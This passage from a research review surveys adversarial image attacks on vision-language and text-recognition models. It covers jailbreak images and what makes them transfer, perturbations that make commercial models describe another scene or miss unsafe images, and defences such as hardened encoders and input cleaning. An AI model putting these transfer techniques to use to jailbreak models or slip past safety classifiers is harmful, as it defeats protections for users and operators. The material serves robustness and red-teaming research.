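The largest study of failed transfer is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models, mainly from the Prismatic collection. They paired one image with many harmful requests and adjusted its pixels to make harmful answers more likely, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Another language model scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

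Every adversarial image worked on the model it was made for, usually in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had learned to refuse harmful requests. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

Optimising an image against eight models at once did not make it transfer to others, although attacking several models together does improve transfer between image classifiers. The image jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as a single model needed, but failed on every model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 1.9 million digits, compared with about 105 digits for the number of possible 20-token GCG suffixes. With so many possible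 pictures, one could contain a separate pattern for each of the eight models and nothing that works on a ninth.

The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. The researchers built four models from the same encoder, the same language model and the same randomly initialised connector, then trained them on overlapping data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with 30% without an attack.

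Attacks worked much better when the attacker had many models closely related to the target. Images computed on eight such models scored nearly as high on most targets as on the models they were made for. The exception was a model whose connector the researchers had trained first alone and then together with the language model. No image transferred to it, even though it had started from the same encoder, language model and connector weights as the others. This supports Gupta and colleagues' view that the connector prevents transfer, but not conclusively, because the language model's weights also changed during the joint training.

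Jailbreak images also failed to transfer from Chameleon, which has no separate connector. Rando and colleagues optimised one image on the 7-billion-parameter version, and it jailbroke that model on 72.5% of 80 test requests. The image never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter version, and it raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request. GCG suffixes computed on the 7-billion-parameter version were less effective than the image on that model, but reached success rates of up to 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6.

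Many of these images worked only with the approximation used to compute gradients. With a different approximation, images made for individual requests still succeeded 47.5% of the time on the unmodified source model, but they did not transfer either. Images that never worked on the unmodified model therefore do not fully explain the failure to transfer.

### A jailbreak image that transferred

Cui and colleagues got much better results by relaxing the wording the image had to produce, requiring the image to keep working when moved, rotated or rescaled, and penalising fine pixel noise. They used a single source model, Qwen2-VL, and the finished image was plainly visible.

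The attack also rewords the harmful request, and the rewording alone can jailbreak a weakly protected model. The table shows the two effects separately on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target | Original request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
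| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the new wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, the image raised the average success rate from 4.3% to 45.9%, so the image itself transferred.

Without the restrictions, the image transferred poorly, much like the earlier failures. It succeeded 63.3% of the time on Qwen2-VL but averaged 29.9% on the four targets, barely above the 25.5% from the wording alone. With the restrictions but a conventional target text, the average was about 40%, and with both changes it was about 58%. This is good evidence that too much freedom had prevented transfer.

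The restricted images developed shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that such shapes transfer because vision-language models learn to read text regardless of architecture. If so, the attack exploits a feature that the models share with TrOCR, though the main evidence for this is how the images look.

Attacks transferred less well to commercial models. On three small models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), the average success rate rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3% with one. These figures combine the effects of the image and the wording.

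### Making a model describe another scene

The attacks that work best on commercial models slightly alter a photograph of, say, a butterfly so that models describe a different photograph, such as one of a person in bed with cats. The attacker uses CLIP encoders to make the altered photograph's vector more similar to that of the target photograph, rather than optimising the text that any model writes.

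*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which compares random parts of the altered image with the target instead of always comparing the whole. It uses three CLIP encoders at once and can change each colour value by up to 16/255. To test it, the researchers asked a commercial model to describe both the altered image and the target. Another model rated how similar the two descriptions were from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The researchers also labelled each target with keywords and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered image.

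| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Over half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The 95% success rate on GPT-4o therefore means that the model usually described something related to the target, but only occasionally described the target fully. Success rates also fell with the perturbation budget, from 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 at 8/255 to 26% and 1% at 4/255.

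Comparing whole images brought the altered image closest to the target in the source encoders, but here too, the images that did best on the source models transferred worst. AttackVLM, an earlier attack with the same aim, compared whole images on one encoder and succeeded at most 2% of the time on the three commercial models.

A failed attack can still affect the output. When AnyAttack, another earlier method, failed to make Gemini 2.0 describe the target, the model gave a vague description, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 76% of cases. The success rates in the table don't include this damage.

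### From M-Attack to O-Attack

FOA-Attack (2025) extended this approach by also matching the features of individual patches. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared FOA-Attack and M-Attack with a new method, O-Attack, on ten recent commercial models. All three attacks used the same three CLIP encoders and a budget of 16/255. This time, the similarity had to exceed 0.5.

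| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 77.1% |

O-Attack had the highest success rate on all ten models, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Two other recent attacks, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, averaged about 65%, so O-Attack improved on the best earlier method by about 12 percentage points. On fourteen other models, most of them open, O-Attack averaged 81.7%.

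M-Attack's reported success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, but much of that drop may come from the stricter success rule used for the newer models. On Claude, the rate rose from 29% on version 3.5 to 42.8% on Sonnet 4.6 despite the stricter rule. The two studies therefore do not show that newer models are generally harder to fool.

Even the stricter rule allows large mistakes in detail, since the judge's instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or lack details. In one example, the source image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, and several models described sheep looking out of a red vehicle. But AnyAttack, with the same limit on the size of the disturbance, succeeded only 2.1% of the time, so chance successes seem rare.

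Smaller budgets reduced the success rate here too. On six of the models, O-Attack averaged 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 16/255, the root-mean-square change was about 11 of 255 steps, over four times the largest change that Beerens and Higham made to TrOCR's images.

Several features of O-Attack are meant to keep the altered image from fitting any one encoder too closely. It compares the altered image with the target in several late layers of each encoder and randomly disables some units during the optimisation. It also favours images that look like the target to all the encoders, including when the image is cropped:

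score = average similarity − λ · variance of the similarities

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one altered image has similarities to the target of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three encoders, and another has 0.68 in all three. The first has the higher average, 0.70, but its variance is 0.08. With λ = 1 it scores 0.62, and the second image wins with 0.68.

When units were not randomly disabled, the average over six models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. Olivier and colleagues also needed this technique to make attacks on speech recognisers transfer. With only one CLIP encoder as its source, O-Attack averaged 60.0% on the same six models, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with three source encoders.

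### What the similarity analysis shows

Nie and colleagues used CKA to help choose which layers to attack. They ran 1,000 photographs and captions through two CLIP models, and compared CLIP's image vectors with those of two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. CLIP's image and text vectors were similar across a group of late layers, although its training aligns them only at the output. The similarity between CLIP's vision encoders and those of the other models also peaked before the final layer.

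This is a reason to attack more than the final layer, but it doesn't explain why the attack works on commercial models. Outsiders can't compute the same scores for GPT-5.4 or Claude because they don't have access to the models' internal vectors. LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 were also among the five easiest to fool of the 24 models tested, so they may not be typical. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that CKA similarity alone does not guarantee transfer, and the rotated networks discussed earlier show why.

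With only its scoring rule, and without the extra layers, the captions or the random disabling, O-Attack had an average success rate of 59.8% on six models. Adding everything else raised this to 81.4%. The extra layers are therefore part of a gain of about 22 points, and most of O-Attack's success does not depend on them.

### Does more reasoning help?

In the experiments, reasoning before answering did little to protect models from attack. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, almost the same as with GPT-4o. With Claude 3.7, the rate was 37% without extended reasoning and 35% with it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reason only in text and have much the same vision components as their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning would then start from any mistake the encoder had made, such as representing a butterfly as a person in bed.

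Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently protect them. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. They conclude that reasoning can amplify the error an attack causes, and show an image that fooled the model only when it reasoned. However, with 100 images per level, a difference of six points could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that reasoning does not protect a model than that it makes the model more vulnerable.

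### Architecture and training in image retrieval

The commercial models' designs are mostly secret, so attacks on them cannot show whether transfer depends on architecture or training. CLIP allows a more direct comparison because it exists both as a transformer and as a convolutional network, ResNet-101. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked both versions, along with ALBEF and TCL, two other models trained on images and captions.

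The models had to find the caption that belonged to a photograph, or the photograph that belonged to a caption. The attack could change each colour value by at most 2/255 and replace one word in the caption. It succeeded if the model's first choice was wrong. The table gives the average success rate across the two tasks.

| Source | CLIP transformer | CLIP ResNet | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
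| CLIP transformer | – | 84.1% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| CLIP ResNet | 72.1% | – | 33.7% | 36.6% |
| ALBEF | 66.1% | 69.8% | – | 77.2% |
| TCL | 64.5% | 68.4% | 72.7% | – |

Attacks crossed easily between the transformer and convolutional versions of CLIP. Neither version was a good source for attacks on ALBEF, though at least one should have been if a shared architecture mattered most. With ALBEF as the target, switching the source from the CLIP ResNet to the CLIP transformer added about 7 points, while switching from the CLIP transformer to TCL added about 32. The pattern was the same with TCL as the target.

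Both versions of CLIP are easy to fool, so the 84.1% success rate overstates the effect of sharing CLIP's training. Attacks from ALBEF and TCL also fooled the CLIP ResNet about 69% of the time, so sharing CLIP's training added about 15 percentage points on that target. It added only 6 to 8 points on the CLIP transformer. ALBEF and TCL may also share more than their training, such as parts of their design.

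It is also unclear how much of this transfer comes from the images. When the researchers computed the attack on the CLIP transformer and tested it on TCL, altering only the image succeeded 13.9% of the time in one direction and 18.7% in the other, while altering only the text succeeded 20.1% and 40.4% of the time. Replacing a word can make a caption a worse description of the photograph, so a text attack can work on any model without exploiting a shared weakness. The study supports the finding from speech recognition that training matters more than architecture, but the evidence is weaker for attacks that change only pixels.

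### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the attacks have different goals. Vision-language models are built to describe photographs, and they usually describe whatever their encoders detect. A jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse, which varies between developers.

An attacker can sometimes defeat a safety measure without having to overcome a refusal. When Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether images were unsafe, O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Both models could miss these images while still following their instructions, because the altered images seemed to show harmless scenes. It therefore matters whether an attack changes how a model interprets an image or how it behaves, regardless of whether the result is harmful.

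An attack's goal can't fully explain why it fails to transfer, because attacks with less demanding goals have also failed. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Bailey and colleagues, who optimised images on two vision-language models at once for goals other than jailbreaking and still found no transfer.

The attacker's objective probably matters too. The failed jailbreaks used gradients from a model's text output back to the pixels, so they could exploit peculiarities of that model's connector and language model. M-Attack and O-Attack instead alter an image so that the encoder's vectors for it resemble those for a real scene. The target's connector can then translate that scene as it would an ordinary photograph. These attacks can work even if the models' internal vectors don't align, which may be why they avoid the problem that Gupta and colleagues describe.

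But attacking an encoder does not ensure transfer. AttackVLM attacked encoders and almost never worked on commercial models. WASP, the watermark attack on documents, targets the vectors that leave the connector and gained only a few points when transferred between model families. Cui and colleagues optimised a model's output instead, and still got a jailbreak to transfer.

Overfitting to the source model would explain more of these results than the attack's goal or the choice of what to optimise. M-Attack improved on AttackVLM by using random parts of the image and several encoders, O-Attack improved on M-Attack by adding more variation, and Cui and colleagues' jailbreak stopped transferring well when they removed the restrictions. A larger perturbation budget cannot explain the successes, because the jailbreak images that failed had no limit on how much the image could change. The goal still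 seems to matter, because even the restricted jailbreak was far from reliable on commercial models.

None of these studies varied only the attack's goal. A study could do this by optimising images on a model's text output, under the same restrictions, to produce either a false description or a jailbreak. If false descriptions transferred much better, the goal would be the main reason for the conflict. If both transferred equally well, the early jailbreaks probably failed to transfer because they overfitted their source models.

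### Shared weakness or shared recognition?

O-Attack may succeed partly because the models recognise a faint picture that is really there, while people notice only the stronger one. Its perturbations contain contours of the target scene, and Seed 2.0, the hardest of the 24 models to fool, described one altered image as a composite. If so, the attack's success does not necessarily mean that the models share a flaw. It would still rely on features the models share, but some of those features would be robust, like the visible traces that Goh found in the mislabelled-image experiment.

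The attack still makes models fail at ordinary tasks. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original photographs, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on altered ones. A person would normally answer from the original scene, which remains clearly visible, so the models share at least a tendency to give too much weight to the fainter picture.

Text reading is harder to attack this way. An attack on an image description succeeds if the description has roughly the intended subject, whereas changing "not" to "now" requires getting one character exactly right and leaving the rest unchanged. TrOCR was also trained to transcribe lines of text, so nothing in that training would lead it to output the name of a scene that CLIP recognises. O-Attack's high success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could make TrOCR and a vision-language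 model read the same wrong word. Better evidence would come from testing an attack that made a written word resemble another word in several text-reading encoders at once, with the same measures against overfitting.

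## Does hardening a shared encoder protect the models built on it?

If several models inherit a weakness from one encoder, repairing that encoder should protect all of them. Beerens and Higham did not test their claim about TrOCR this way, but other researchers have done so with CLIP. Many vision-language models contain an exact copy of CLIP's vision encoder, so researchers can swap in a hardened version without changing the rest of the model and see which attacks still work.

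### Training on the worst case

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which trains it on attacked inputs instead of clean ones. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. PGD approximates the inner maximum again each time an image is used, because a perturbation that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

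Hardened networks usually do worse on clean images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, this is expected, because hardening stops the network from using features that are useful but not robust.

### A replacement for CLIP

CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "A photo of a dog". TeCoA, an early method for hardening CLIP, uses this comparison for adversarial training on ImageNet, with the class names as captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems. The training ignores captions outside ImageNet's classes. It also depends only on the angle between vectors, so their lengths can change freely, even though a vision-language model's connector uses the lengths too.

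Their own method, FARE, needs no captions or labels. It trains the new encoder φ to give attacked images the vectors that the original encoder φ_org gives the clean ones:

L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖₂²

The clean image x is one of the permitted values of z, so if the loss is r², the new encoder's vectors for the clean image and for any attacked version are all within r of the old encoder's vector for the clean image. An attack within the budget therefore can't move the new encoder's output by more than 2r. PGD may miss the true maximum, so this bound isn't guaranteed in practice. But the small distance between the old and new vectors explains why one can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining anything else. The training took two passes through ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

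The table shows how LLaVA performed with each encoder on clean images and under attack. The attacker had full access to the model, including the hardened encoder, and could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Caption score, clean and attacked | General questions, clean and attacked | Questions about text, clean and attacked |
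|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 and 3.1 | 74.5% and 0.0% | 37.1% and 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 and 35.3 | 63.2% and 31.7% | 20.7% and 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 and 40.9 | 68.3% and 30.5% | 27.6% and 10.9% |

Replacing LLaVA's CLIP encoder with the FARE encoder, with every other weight unchanged, raised accuracy on general questions under attack from zero to about 30%. Much of LLaVA's weakness must therefore lie in CLIP's weights. However, an attack still reduced the accuracy of the FARE version by more than half.

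### Attacks that stopped crossing

OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model, which receives image features through cross-attention. Schlarmann and colleagues computed attacks on each model and tested the resulting images on the other. Images made on OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, and images made on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's from about 80 to 8.3. When the target model used the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 and OpenFlamingo 75.7 on the same images, about as high as on clean photographs.

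This is good evidence that a shared encoder can give otherwise different models the same weakness. It also shows that an image attack can succeed when the connectors differ. But the attack's goal matters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images did not transfer even between models with the same encoder.

It is less clear from the experiment why the transfer stopped. FARE changes the encoder's weights, and images fitted closely to the old weights might have failed on any new weights. Fine-tuning CLIP for just as long on clean images would be a control. Also, all the attack images came from models that used the original CLIP. If many developers adopted the same hardened encoder, an attacker could compute images on that encoder, and the tests do not show how well those would transfer.

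Hardening worked better against attacks that had to produce an exact sentence. With the original CLIP, Schlarmann's group could make LLaVA output any of six chosen texts on every photograph they tried, with a budget of 2/255. With FARE, the attack never succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. But in *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the attack succeeded against FARE 65% of the time at 16/255.

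Results between these budgets conflict. At 8/255, Wang's group measured a success rate of 1.7% after 5,000 attack steps, while Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report that most attacks succeeded after 10,000 steps. Malik's group also used different target texts and a FARE encoder retrained for larger images, so the extra steps may not fully explain the difference. But Schlarmann and colleagues also found that a 500-step attack was much weaker than a 10,000-step one, so a low success rate can mean that the attack stopped too early.

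### Can the rest of the model make up for a weak encoder?

Malik, Naseer and Khan also tried keeping the original CLIP and training the connector and language model on attacked images. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero. Wang's group tried something similar, and their model collapsed.

The failure makes sense if the weakness lies in the encoder. If an attacker can alter a photograph of a dog until its vectors match those of a cat, the language model receives the same input for both, and no training can teach it to tell them apart. The failed training does not prove that no suitable connector exists, but the contrast with a hardened encoder is large. With an encoder of CLIP's size pretrained on attacked images throughout, the average caption score under the strongest attack was 41.6 after ordinary training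 of the other parts. Training those parts on attacked images as well raised the score only to 43.5.

Further training of the encoder undid some of the protection. When Malik and colleagues let the vision encoder's weights change during that last stage, the score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, even though the stage used attacked images. TrOCR's designers copied its encoder from DeiT and then trained it on hundreds of millions of text lines, so hardening DeiT first might protect TrOCR much less than hardening CLIP protects LLaVA, which leaves its encoder unchanged.

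A better test would apply FARE to TrOCR's finished encoder. FARE would train a copy of the encoder to give each attacked line the same 576 vectors that the original gives the clean line. The copy would then replace the original encoder, with the decoder unchanged. The training would need only untranscribed images of handwriting. If white-box attacks then mostly failed, the encoder would be the main source of the weakness. If they still worked even though they barely changed the vectors, the decoder must be turning small differences into wrong words.

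### Does fine text survive?

In Schlarmann's experiments, replacing CLIP with FARE preserved 92% of LLaVA's clean accuracy on general questions but only 74% on the questions in TextVQA, which are about writing in photographs, such as signs and packaging. A hardened encoder may ignore the thin strokes of letters along with the faint patterns that attackers exploit, because both are fine detail.

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) later seemed to confirm this. It used much larger encoders, trained on attacked images from the web and then from ImageNet, and retrained the rest of LLaVA around them. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, its caption score was 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE. But its accuracy on clean TextVQA images was only 24.3%, compared with 33.4% for FARE and 44.1% for the original CLIP.

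The 2026 study includes encoders with and without the final ImageNet stage, and its results suggest that this stage causes most of the loss. The attacked scores below are for the strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Caption score, clean and attacked | Questions about text, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 and 1.6 | 42.9% and 0.0% |
| FARE | 108.7 and 17.9 | 31.0% and 5.7% |
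| Hardened on web images, then on ImageNet | 106.3 and 43.9 | 21.0% and 8.1% |
| Hardened on web images only | 122.7 and 57.2 | 42.3% and 17.8% |

The version without the ImageNet stage read text in clean images twice as well and was also harder to attack. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve writing, whereas web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. The last two encoders in the table are larger than CLIP, but a version the same size as CLIP still answered 39.0% of the questions about text correctly. *Double Visual Defense*, which also hardened its encoder on web images from the start, reports 45.1% on clean images, compared with 46.1% for an unhardened CLIP at the same resolution and 27.1% for FARE.

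Hardening therefore doesn't have to destroy an encoder's ability to read text, but reading is still easier to attack than captioning. Under a weaker attack at 4/255, the best encoder in the table kept 89% of its caption score but only 76% of its accuracy on text.

The text in TextVQA images is also much easier to read than the text in a document. These encoders take images of about 336 × 336 pixels, so an 80-character line printed across a page would have about 4 pixels per character. None of the four studies tested scanned pages or handwriting. *Double Visual Defense* reports that when its hardened models were attacked at 16/255, parts of the target sentence began to appear in the image as visible writing. Faint patterns no longer worked, so the attack apparently relied on a feature that people use too. A text-recognition model that failed only when another word was visibly written into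 the image would have lost most of its adversarial weakness.

### Cleaning the image before reading it

A defence can also process the image before the text-recognition model reads it, leaving the model unchanged. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Training penalises the autoencoder for changing how examples connect and form loops when it compresses them. The idea is that a perturbation disturbs local relations between pixels but leaves this overall structure intact, so the rebuilt image should lose the perturbation and keep the letters.

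They tested it against an adversarial watermark attack similar to Chen and Xu's, on three CTC readers and two readers with attention decoders, none of which is a transformer like TrOCR.

| Reader | Decoder | Attack success rate without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | CTC | 100% | 78.8% |
| Rosetta | CTC | 99.8% | 44.1% |
| STAR-Net | CTC | 98.9% | 65.2% |
| RARE | Attention | 99.9% | 87.7% |
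| TRBA | Attention | 99.8% | 60.8% |

The same cleaning step helped all five text-recognition models. This is better evidence that the perturbations are fragile than that the models share a weakness, because perturbations that exploit different weaknesses can be fragile in the same way. The method did not work on whole words, so the researchers split each word into characters, cleaned those separately and put them back together. Joined handwriting would be hard to split this way.

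Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker took the defence into account. Kumar and colleagues tested this only on classifiers of single digits and letters. An adaptive attack that replaced the cleaning step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients succeeded 81.1% of the time on digits and 84.5% on letters. An attack that averaged over random transformations succeeded only 9.2% and 28.3% of the time. The researchers emphasise the second result, but an attacker can choose the stronger method. The two attacks combined succeeded 36.6% and 44.3% of the time, less than the first alone, which suggests the combined attack was poorly optimised.

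Adding random noise to images is a defence with a similar limit. Malik, Naseer and Khan added noise to attacked images before giving them to LLaVA with the original CLIP, and its scores recovered to about the level of hardened models. The noise raised the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for the attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. It still helped when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, but not against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. FARE's figures are lower than those often reported for such defences, but they already include attacks computed on the hardened model.

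*ArmorOCR* (2026) targets text that people can read but models fail to find or recognise, rather than small perturbations. Its training improved performance on such text while preserving general OCR ability.

### Pushing representations apart

Language models from different developers may have no weights in common, so there is no shared part to replace. Wertheizer and colleagues used a training method called AnchorRep to make models less alike on harmful prompts. It nearly stopped attacks from transferring, but it also taught the models to refuse.

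The researchers' comparison helps to separate the two effects. They retrained Mistral with different weights on the dissimilarity term and kept the other terms, including the one for refusal. Before the defence, 36% of transferred attacks succeeded.

| Weight on dissimilarity | CKA with the other model on harmful prompts | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in wrongly refused prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
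| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Refusal training was enough to stop attacks from transferring, even when nothing in the training made the models dissimilar. Training for dissimilarity, at the chosen weight, seems to have made the model more selective about what it refused. These figures fit better with a defence that works by teaching refusal than with Wertheizer and colleagues' claim that dissimilarity is the core of the protection. They are weak evidence that the vulnerability lies in representations the models share.

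The defence also helped against attackers with full access to the retrained model. Across five attacks and five models, it reduced the attack success rate in 21 of 25 cases and never increased it. The main exception was an attack that changes the prompt's vectors directly instead of its words, which still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two models with 14 billion parameters. Someone who can only type text cannot do this, but a vision-language model places vectors computed from an image among those of the prompt, and an attacker who controls the image can partly control those vectors. Protecting a language model against transferred text attacks may therefore do little to protect a vision-language model built on it.
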